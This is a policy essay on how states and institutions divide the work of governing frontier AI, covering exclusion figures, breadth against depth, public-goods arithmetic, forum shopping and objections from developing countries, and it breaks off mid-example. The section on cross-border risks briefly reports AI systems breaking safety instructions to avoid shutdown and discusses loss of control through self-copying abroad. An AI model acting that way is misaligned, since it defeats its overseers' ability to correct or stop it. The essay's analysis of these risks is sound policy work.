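# Inclusive and fragmented international governance of advanced AI: how states and institutions divide the work

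## The states, bodies and tasks involved

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to programming, whereas earlier systems mostly did one job each. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the leading models, but people worldwide use them and bear the consequences when something goes wrong. Governments have therefore begun to deal with the risks together by commissioning scientific assessments, agreeing on principles, testing models and, less often, making law. No single organisation is in charge of this work. Some of it takes place at the United Nations, where every member state has a seat, and much of it in smaller groups that choose their own members.

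The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers in Beijing wrote with contributors from many countries, defines frontier AI by what models can do. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. This definition makes sense scientifically, but it leaves open which models an agreement between states would cover.

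### Why the risks cross borders

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Malicious use is the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders, because a criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to attack people in a third. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are hard to maintain once a developer releases a model's parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model and remove its safeguards by further training, and the developer can neither monitor nor prevent this. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel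 on AI* (2026), the first report from a panel of 40 scientists from every region, describes this as a gap between open and closed models. A government that permits an open-weight release is in practice deciding for every other government too.

Accidents spread across borders because the same model, with any faults it has, runs in many countries at once. Most states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to the United Nations panel. They also cannot count on hearing about faults from other countries. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference team assessed up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

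Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's command and people cannot regain control of it. The evidence for this risk is thinner. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the panel's scientists know of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Scientists still have a poor understanding of how such behaviour would lead to a disaster outside the laboratory. But a system that copied itself onto computers abroad would be beyond the legal reach of the government of the country where it started.

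Races between states make all of this harder to manage. A government that slows its own developers bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while the added safety benefits everyone, including rivals, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) warned of "AI arms races" and of a race to the bottom on safety and rights, and argued that only global rules could prevent them.

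### Where the developers and the computing power are

According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives lower totals for the same year, with 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. It uses a February 2026 snapshot of a database whose maintainers are still adding older models, which may explain part of the gap. "Notable" is also a matter of judgement. It covers models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or drew many citations, so the list includes more than frontier models. Companies produced more than 90% of the models in both counts, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba led the Stanford list.

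Computing power, the other scarce ingredient, is even more concentrated. The panel reports that in 2025, 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. China's share is less certain because the researchers worked from customs records, which smugglers try to avoid. In April 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total.

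Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A few places without a leading AI developer still matter a great deal because the supply chain depends on companies based there. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Europe's ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

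An agreement among very few governments could cover most AI developers and hardware, but nearly all the states exposed to the risks would have no part in it. The main dispute over how to organise AI governance is which of these facts should count for more.

### Kinds of body and kinds of commitment

Universal bodies, such as the United Nations and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, admit every state on formally equal terms. Clubs are small groups that choose their members. The G7, for example, consists of seven large advanced economies, and the European Union also takes part. Regional bodies, such as the African Union, draw their members from one part of the world. Bilateral arrangements involve only two governments, as when the United States and Britain agree to cooperate on testing. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,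 follows a classic definition by which relations become multilateral when three or more states coordinate under general principles of conduct. By that definition, a club can be multilateral without being universal, and writers who call a body "multilateral" may mean a club or a universal body.

Most of the prominent arrangements for AI restrict who may join. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen bodies and texts by their membership rules. Only four were open to every state: UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue (treated as a single case), and two Chinese initiatives, one of which was still a proposal in June 2026. Four of the other eleven screened members by shared values such as democracy and human rights. The researchers picked well-known cases from each political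 bloc, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field, in which an earlier inventory found more than a hundred institutions.

Political scientists call such a field a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping bodies and agreements that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed a single international agency for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted "something less elegant", with several institutions performing several functions. The prediction has held up well. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes young and partly overlapping arrangements.

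Legal force is separate from membership. A binding commitment, or hard law, creates a legal duty for those who accept it, as a treaty does for the states that ratify it. A voluntary commitment, or soft law, carries only political weight. Declarations, principles and most UN General Assembly resolutions are voluntary, however many states support them. For example, UNESCO's recommendation is universal but voluntary, while the European Union's AI Act is regional but binding. The United Nations advisory body counted 29 documents on AI in specific fields from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. It also found 23 binding instruments in fields such as human rights that may apply to AI, but someone would first have to work out what each requires of an AI developer.

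The companies' own promises are also mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. Companies and campaign groups now attend many of the meetings. Natorski argues that their presence has changed less than it seems, since states still decide the agenda, the wording of the text and whether anyone carries it out.

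### Seven tasks

Together, these bodies and governments perform seven tasks. They assess the science so that governments can argue from the same evidence. They hold debates in forums where states explain their positions and sometimes vote. They set principles and collect reports from companies on how they apply them. They test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Governments deal directly with one another, usually in pairs, on matters they would not settle in a larger group. Richer states and international organisations share capacity, meaning the computing power, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to build, use, test or regulate AI. Finally, these bodies and governments make legally binding rules and have outsiders verify that states and companies follow them.

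What a government has to give up varies widely between tasks. Attending a debate takes a delegation's time, while admitting inspectors means revealing secrets. The United Nations advisory body ranked its list of functions on a similar scale of institutional "hardness", from scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. The people it consulted in 2024 said that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such obligations in governing AI as a technology.

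### What the count of 118 states measures

The same advisory body, which the UN Secretary-General formed in October 2023, produced the most widely quoted figure on exclusion. It checked which of the UN's 193 member states were parties to each of a sample of seven international AI initiatives. Seven states were in all of them and 118 were in none.

The sample consisted of the 2019 AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies; the group that drafted the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation (2022–2024); a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

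| Initiatives joined, out of seven | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

To be included, an initiative had to be prominent, span more than one region, and come from outside the United Nations. A state generally counted as a party if it had endorsed the initiative's document; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself.

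These rules determine much of the result. Only G7 members issue a G7 ministers' statement, so at most seven states could have endorsed all seven initiatives, and all seven G7 members did: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Without that statement in the sample, the two states with six endorsements would also have endorsed every initiative, making nine. The top of the table is also a poor guide to AI power, because it does not include China.

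The restriction to initiatives outside the UN matters far more, because it excludes the texts that nearly every state had joined. All 193 member states of UNESCO, whose membership is almost the same as the UN's, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In March 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The advisory body listed both as exclusions in a footnote, along with a second Assembly resolution, on building capacity. If the sample had included the March resolution as an eighth initiative, and joining a unanimous decision counted as endorsement, the number of states in no initiative would have dropped from 118 to zero. Those 118 states would each have been in one of the eight initiatives, and the G7 members in all eight.

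The headline result is fragile, but the inequality remains after the change, and it clearly follows regional lines. All 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one of the sampled initiatives. In Africa, 48 of the 54 states had joined none, as had 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Most of the world was absent when the G7 countries and their partners were writing principles and safety declarations. The advisory body had its own reason to stress this, since it was recommending new UN forums at the time. The General Assembly created two of them in August 2025, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Minkara, 2026).

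The count does not show why states were absent. The OECD principles, the Council of Europe convention and the G7's later Hiroshima process on AI are all open to states beyond the founders, as the advisory body acknowledged, though it doubted that this would bring in enough states quickly enough. Some of the 118 may have been excluded, while others may not have tried to join or had no official to send. Endorsement is also weak evidence of influence, because a state can sign a declaration that others have written. The figures stop in mid-2024, and the advisory body expected its survey of the field to be out of date within months.

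Later writers have dropped most of these conditions. IISD, a research institute, summarised the UN's press release in 2024 with the phrase "missing altogether", and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) describes the 118 states as "completely absent" from seven "major" initiatives, without mentioning that UN texts were excluded. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes a different claim, that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. That may well be true, but counting endorsements cannot establish it. Even the United Nations panel wrote in July 2026 that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", and credited the figure to the UN's trade and development agency. Five days after the panel published this, governments met in Geneva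 for the first Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state.

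## Should every state take part? Breadth against depth

Every government can speak at the Global Dialogue. It is harder to settle whether every government should also help write safety rules, see test results or approve limits on developers, because diplomats usually have to trade breadth against depth. Breadth is the number of states that join an agreement, and depth is how much the agreement makes them change. Rules that 193 governments accept tend to be limited to what the most reluctant will accept. Five governments can agree on something stricter, but the other 188 remain free to ignore it.

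In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine whether one organisation or many should govern AI. That is separate from the question of who may join, since a single organisation can be a closed club and a fragmented system can include bodies that admit everyone. The two questions are linked, however, because they concluded that a central body will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Their example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the US president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left, and the other parties kept the weaker terms.

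Breadth also slows negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months and cut tariffs by 38% among 125 parties. The larger group made the deeper cut but took about seven years longer. The two rounds were forty years apart and differed in much besides size, but a delay that long would matter for AI. Ninety-one months is nearly twice the time from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2026.

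Smaller groups can also enforce stricter rules, for a reason the economist Scott Barrett gave in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). No world government can punish a state that breaks an agreement, so the other parties must, often by withdrawing their own cooperation. This threat deters only if carrying it out would hurt the offender and leave the others better off than not doing so. Two countries that share a polluted lake can meet both conditions, because once one resumes polluting, the other gains little by holding back. If one of a hundred countries breaks an agreement, the other ninety-nine can punish it this way only by giving up protection they all enjoy, and the offender can guess that they will not. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries implemented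 it anyway.

Payments and trade penalties can help a treaty attract many states without weakening its obligations, as they did for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Developing countries received money for the extra cost of complying under its 1990 amendments, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. By 2006 the parties were phasing out almost 100 chemicals worldwide. UNESCO's recommendation and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI include neither payments nor penalties.

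Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI bodies and texts from zero to five. A body earned a point if it had a secretariat, another if it had a budget, and others for voting rules, a public charter and a defined membership. The scores allow a rough check on whether broad participation goes with weaker institutions in this field too. The four universal cases average 2.0 points and the eleven restricted ones 2.9. But the gap comes entirely from two Chinese initiatives, one a declaration and the other still a proposal. Without them, the universal average is 3.0. Admitting every state has evidently not stopped the UN and UNESCO from building formal structures. The scores do not measure how strict the rules are, however, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both legally binding, came from restricted bodies.

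### Harm to states that had no say

The moral case for including every state is that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have some say in it. A model released by a company in one country can make possible a fraud, an attack or an accident that harms people in another. By this argument, the second country's government should have a part in deciding which models companies may release, and with what safeguards.

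The factual step is sound, but a claim to "some say" does not by itself justify an equal seat everywhere. A right to submit evidence, or to demand an explanation after an accident, would also be a say. Someone in an excluded country might reasonably prefer strict rules written by five foreign governments to weak ones her own government helped write.

That preference makes sense only if the five will look after her. Small groups deal with the dangers they share with outsiders but neglect those that only outsiders face. Barrett's chapter gives examples of both from medicine. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines because Americans were catching polio, and the whole world ended up using the vaccines. Diseases that threaten only poor countries got much less attention. Barrett quotes an estimate that in 2000 a tenth of the world's medical research money went to the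 90% of the disease burden that fell on the poorest people.

AI risks divide in a similar way. A pandemic designed with a model's help would reach the members of any club, so they have a strong reason to guard against it, which protects everyone else too. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in a language few of their citizens speak is closer to a tropical disease. The argument from harm is strong for risks of this second kind, which nobody inside the club has a motive to raise. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, although people use it most often there.

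### A weak link anywhere

Criminals with a copy of an open-weight model, or a stolen closed one, can run it in whichever country watches them least. Strict policing elsewhere then gives little protection, and everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest policing. If AI misuse is a weakest-link problem of this kind, leaving out any state endangers all the others.

Barrett uses the term "weakest-link" for one kind of public good, which is something that one user cannot use up and from which nobody can exclude others. He counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, along with the eradication of smallpox, because one country with the virus could reinfect the rest. A best-shot good needs only a single sufficient effort. Barrett's short article in Resources, *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, which one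 country would find it worthwhile to deflect for everybody. If the country with most to gain values the result at B and the work costs C, it has reason to pay alone whenever B is greater than C. When B is smaller than C but the benefits to all countries together exceed C, several countries must share the cost. A summation good, such as a stable climate, depends on the total of everyone's efforts, and each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

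Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a public good to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. AI safety consists of several such goods. A reliable method for controlling advanced models would be a best-shot good, since one laboratory could find it and publish it for everyone. Preventing misuse of copied models looks more like eradicating smallpox, which required every country to take part.

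An invented example shows how much the weakest-link structure matters. Suppose that each of 193 states has an independent 0.5% chance per year of a serious safeguard failure. The chance that every state gets through the year without one is 0.995^193, or about 38%, which leaves a 62% chance of at least one failure. If 20 states cut their own chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure falls only to about 59%. Halving it would require 149 states to make the same improvement, and if all 193 did, it would fall to about 18%.

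The assumption that states fail independently is doubtful, because they use the same few models and one newly discovered weakness could defeat safeguards in many places at once. In the extreme case, where states all fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is 0.5% a year, but that failure would strike 193 countries on the same day. The result also depends on the assumption that every state starts with the same chance of failure. If all the danger were in 20 states, improving those 20 would cut the chance of a failure from 9.5% to 2%, and improving the other 173 would make no difference.

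Advocates of a small group can reply that someone has to build a dangerous model before anyone can copy it. If every government with a leading developer required safeguards and made the developer protect the model's parameters, attackers elsewhere would have nothing dangerous to download. This is correct, but the group would have its own weakest-link problem, because one permissive government is enough to undo the work of the rest. The group also cannot recall models that are already public. And the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls over time, so more countries would have to join.

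The smallpox campaign suggests that the weakest-link argument is a strong case for helping every state take part, but a weaker one for having all 193 governments draft the rules. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from others. This help cost about $100 million and saved the world some $1.35 billion a year, yet donors gave so grudgingly that the campaign nearly failed. Poor countries paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their own borders. Barrett doubts that treaties suit weakest-link goods, because joining a treaty is voluntary and these goods need every country to contribute. Signing a declaration on AI also does not give a government the investigators or laboratories it lacks.

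The same arithmetic counts against inclusion when states have to keep a secret. Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards hold information that an attacker could use. If each government that receives their findings has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them each year, sharing with five governments creates a 2.5% yearly risk of a leak, and sharing with 193 creates a 62% risk. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads the findings, but not to limit who agrees on what developers must test for. Most states belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, but it does not share everything its inspectors learn with all of them.

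### When a few states hold most of the risk

Some dangers arise mainly where companies train the most capable models, and for these a strict agreement among a few states reduces risk more than a mild one among all states. In a second invented example, the world faces 100 points of risk, distributed in proportion to the capacity to build advanced AI. A group of states with 90% of that capacity could agree to halve its risk, or every state could join a milder pact that cuts risk by a tenth. The smaller group's agreement would remove 45 points, compared with 10 for the global pact.

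| Arrangement | Points covered | Cut | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 90% of capacity | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| The same group after a member with 40 points leaves | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Pact of all states | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The group does better even after losing a large member, as long as that member's own risk doesn't rise. Barrett describes how, when some countries restrict a polluting industry, production moves to those that do not. If AI developers moved to the state that left, or that state sped up to exploit its rivals' restraint, its risk might rise from 40 points to 60. The group would still remove 25 points, but total risk would fall by only five, half of what the mild pact achieves.

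The United Nations panel's figures for large computing clusters happen to be close to those in the example, with 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China. If we crudely assume that risk follows computing power, a pact between these two countries to halve their risk would remove 45 points. The United States acting alone would remove 37.5 points, and China acting alone would remove 7.5, which is less than a mild universal pact that included the United States. Without the United States, the universal pact would remove only 2.5. Whether breadth or depth works better therefore depends largely on whether the United States would accept mild rules after refusing strict ones, as negotiators at the Paris talks bet it would.

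Accidents in training and the pressure to cut corners in a race resemble the second example, because they arise where the leading developers are. Misuse of open-weight models resembles the first. Loss of control resembles the second example while developers can still prevent it, but it resembles the first once a system has copied itself abroad, because people everywhere then have to find the copies.

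Keeping the group small does not make its promises reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that governments may sign a safety agreement and secretly carry on through classified programmes or private companies, and that they also change course after elections. A 2023 US order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended when a new administration took over. A similar change could lead a member to leave the group without provocation from any foreign government.

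Small groups usually reach strict agreements because their members want similar things, but a group that held 90% of AI capacity would have to include the United States and China, which regard each other as their main rival. Existing clubs do not solve this problem. According to Natorski, the restricted bodies that took up AI had already chosen their members by wealth or location. The G7 therefore includes several states with few advanced models and leaves out China, so evidence that a small group could do more than the UN does not show that the G7 is the right group.

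### Keeping rules that others wrote

Advocates of inclusion expect a government to comply more with a rule it helped to draft than with one it received as a finished text, because it could remove the parts it cannot carry out and has a reputation to protect when the rule takes effect. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a meeting at which Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, argued that trust comes from inclusion and objective evidence. He also observed that AI advances much faster than the usual policy cycle, which is the main difficulty with including everyone.

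Compliance seems to depend more on what a state gains by complying than on whether it helped write the rules. Canada took part in the Kyoto negotiations and ratified the treaty, yet its emissions exceeded its limit by over 30%, according to Barrett's account for Resources. He blames the treaty, which gave Canada no incentive to comply. By contrast, more than a hundred states eventually joined the trading system that a small group had started in 1947, and accepted rules they had not written because membership opened markets to them.

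Many governments that take part in a universal negotiation may have no more influence on the text than if they had stayed out. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, quote the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to international rules to the consent computer users give when they upgrade an operating system.

If states will accept rules written without them when the benefits are large enough, the order in which they join becomes a tool. Earlier scholars had mostly asked why states want multilateral bodies. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied the standards, order and speed of admission. They argued that a body can achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with the states that most want it and adds the others later than if it admits everyone at once.

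Suppose five states want safety rules of strictness 8, 7, 4, 2 and 1 on a ten-point scale. If all five found the body and decide by majority, they settle on 4, because a majority would reject anything stricter and a different majority would reject anything looser. If only the first three found it, they settle on 7, and the other two join later if the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of the stricter rules. Once all five are members, however, the states that prefer 4, 2 and 1 form a majority and can vote the rules back down to 4. The founders can prevent this by requiring four votes out of five to weaken the rules.

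For AI, starting small in this way requires founders that want strict rules and also control something outsiders want, such as chips, advanced models or safety test results. The states that want strict rules may not be the ones that control these things. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that the powerful states leading AI development might be the most averse to global regulation, and those states had already resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. If the founders had little to offer, outsiders would have no reason to join, however good the rules were.

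### Rival bodies and forum shopping

The last main argument for inclusion is that states shut out of a club resent its rules, and those with enough money and influence found their own bodies. Governments and companies then follow the easier of the two sets of rules, so the club's strictness achieves little. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, looks like an example. Guey and colleagues describe its proposed design as open, without the values test that some Western-led clubs apply.

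The example only partly fits the warning. China was outside the G7 and the OECD, but it belongs to the UN and UNESCO, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and still proposed a new organisation. Guey and colleagues classify the proposal as what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. A state can be dissatisfied without being excluded, for example because it wants a body where it sets the agenda, so universal membership would make rival bodies less likely but would not prevent them.

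Rival bodies also make forum shopping possible, which means taking a matter to the body most likely to give the outcome one wants. A state that expects to lose in one body can take its proposal to another whose mandate covers the same subject, or threaten to do so to win concessions in the first. Cihon and colleagues distinguish moving to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete. In their main example, developing countries wanted to deal with intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, but developed countries pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite the developing countries' protests.

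In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The G7 rejected the plan in 2019 after the United States opposed it, and the sponsors took the negotiations to the OECD. Companies may also be choosing between venues. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give the UN's internet forum the same priority.

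*The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argued that fragmented international law favours powerful states, which keep it that way partly on purpose. George Downs had co-written the case for starting small nine years earlier. In a parliament, weak parties gain influence by trading votes, so that one supports another's farm bill in return for help with a school. Weak states could do the same in a body that handled many subjects, but they have nothing to trade when each subject has its own narrow body. Powerful states can also threaten to leave a body that would lose its importance without them, which a small country cannot do.

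Benvenisti and Downs list four ways in which powerful states keep governance fragmented. They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate in one-off or infrequent meetings, deny international officials and judges independent power, and move elsewhere when a body becomes too responsive to weaker states. AI governance, with its occasional summits and separate testing arrangements, fits this pattern. But the fit is poor evidence of a plan, because governments in a hurry would produce much the same arrangements. Benvenisti and Downs regard the narrow institutions of the 1930s and 1940s as mostly a historical accident. The intellectual property case is better evidence of a plan, because developed countries moved the subject to another body while opponents were objecting.

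Weaker groups sometimes shop for forums as well. Campaigners against landmines, frustrated by slow talks in one UN forum, helped create the separate negotiations that led to the Ottawa Treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines. Cihon and colleagues left open whether forum shopping would help or harm AI governance. Their own examples suggest that it helps those who can leave a forum without losing much, which in AI mostly means the developers and the states that have the developers and the chips.

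### Governing through many bodies

Robert Keohane and David Victor reached a more favourable view of fragmentation by studying climate policy. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010) gives three reasons why two decades of effort had produced many loosely connected arrangements instead of a single system. The problems differed too much for one institution to handle. A comprehensive deal would have required concessions that many governments considered too great. States had also joined different bodies at different times and did not want to give up what they had invested in them. All three reasons also apply to AI. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities and financing computing power in poor countries require different skills and different members.

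Keohane and Victor's case for regime complexes rests on uncertainty. When nobody knows which rules will work, several bodies can try different ones and change them without reopening a global treaty. This uncertainty is at least as great for AI as for climate. But scattered institutions don't always bring this advantage, and they can also create more points at which someone can block progress. Keohane and Victor therefore proposed six tests for a regime complex: whether its parts fit together, whether members answer for failures, whether the rules work and members follow them, whether the rules are clear, whether the arrangements would survive a shock, and whether they keep up with the science. The climate arrangements of 2010 did badly on all six. Keohane and Victor claimed only that improving those arrangements offered more than waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

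Under this proposal, the UN climate convention would keep providing a legal framework, information and a place to negotiate, while smaller groups took on the demanding commitments. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, again recommended small groups of relevant countries, with commitments that match national interests as far as possible. By the standard of relevance, the G7 would be a sensible group for some AI problems but a bad one for any that depends on China.

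Recent writing on AI has moved towards similar mixtures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, favours coalitions over companies or countries acting alone, but doesn't specify how large a coalition should be. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* puts the UN at the centre, but in the role of integrating and coordinating existing bodies, with guidance from the scientific panel. It would build on a shared "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach, which almost any government could endorse and which wouldn't require any developer to change a model.

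*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* reverses the order that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. All states would quickly adopt a broad convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it. They would then add deeper commitments through specific protocols on the most urgent problems, including one on public safety and security. Governments have tried this order before, with opposite results. A general convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol, and one on climate led to Kyoto. Broad initial membership did not decide the outcome in either case. The Montreal parties paid poor countries to comply and restricted trade with those that stayed out, while Kyoto gave the United States no reason to join and Canada no reason to comply.

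## Objections from states with little AI capacity

Many governments with little AI capacity doubt that the proposed rules and forums will serve them. AI governance has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's payments to poor countries for complying. These governments argue that talk of extreme future risks draws attention away from development and the harms people already suffer, and that limits on advanced AI would preserve today's ranking of countries. They also say that a formal seat does little for them without staff, money and technical knowledge, and that whoever convenes or pays for a meeting decides what it discusses.

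Three groups speak for most of these governments. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, usually issues its statements jointly with China. The African Union has 55 members. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted others, including Iran and Indonesia. The countries in these groups, often called the Global South, differ widely. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, includes speeches by ministers from two G77 members. Singapore's minister described hosting an international exchange of AI safety scientists, and Somalia's described a shortage of reliable electricity.

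### Extreme risks and everyday needs

The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay's delegation delivered at the Dialogue, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, opens its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) with almost the same phrase. The G77 proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries obtain knowledge, finance and technology. India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni, had already made a similar argument about the UN's scientific panel in June. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), he accepted that risks deserve rigorous study but said they "should not become the sole focus" of the panel, and asked for equal attention to the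 ways developing countries could benefit.

Extreme risk can displace other concerns only if they compete for something scarce, such as time on an agenda, and it has not taken up much of that time at the UN. The Dialogue had four themes, and opportunities and unequal access came before safety and human rights. Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab criticise this order in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), objecting that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself without asking who profits from it. Some campaigners and researchers who met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue similarly complained that the scientific panel's report led with opportunities, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The objection that extreme risk displaces other concerns applies better to the first AI summit, at Bletchley,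 which the British government called to discuss safety.

In April 2026 the G77 asked for the Dialogue to discuss a present harm of AI: the energy and water that data centres use and the mining of minerals for AI hardware, much of it in developing countries. On 13 May it complained that none of the Dialogue's four themes covered these issues. Nothing suggests that they were passed over in favour of extreme risk.

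The usual reply to the first objection is that the same institutions can deal with both kinds of risk. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) takes roughly this view. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy's four categories of risk as environmental, system-level (such as bias and breaches of data protection), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values. Yet the strategy also asks the African Union's Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "existential risks", and proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security. Investigators who can trace an AI-assisted bank fraud would also be useful after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The overlap is much smaller for loss of control, which calls for specialists in how models behave. A ministry with only a handful of technical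 staff would still have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

### Limits on advanced AI and the nuclear precedent

BRICS leaders expressed the second objection as a right. In their July 2025 statement on AI governance, they declared that all countries, "irrespective of their stage of economic development", may develop and use AI. They warned that technical standards could keep poorer countries out of markets, and that new forms of dependence could follow if a few actors come to control artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They also called for a "prudent approach" to such systems and for work on both immediate and long-term risks. In May 2026 the G77 opposed any attempt to "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". Indonesia's minister made the same point in Geneva, calling for "capacity before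 compliance".

Such governments worry about the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits them to negotiate on disarmament. India refused to join because it objected to permanently dividing states into two classes.

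The promise of peaceful access depended on the suppliers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets the conditions on its members' exports of nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual conditions, although India still had not signed the treaty. This history supports the objection, because treaty members had to accept rules that a group of exporters wrote, while a large country outside the treaty eventually obtained access without giving up its weapons.

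An AI agreement could, however, avoid the nuclear treaty's most resented feature, which is that it stops newcomers but leaves the leaders' arsenals to later talks. A cap on the most capable models would stop the leaders first. Suppose the leading country's models score 100 on some scale of ability, a follower's score 40, and both gain 20 points a year.

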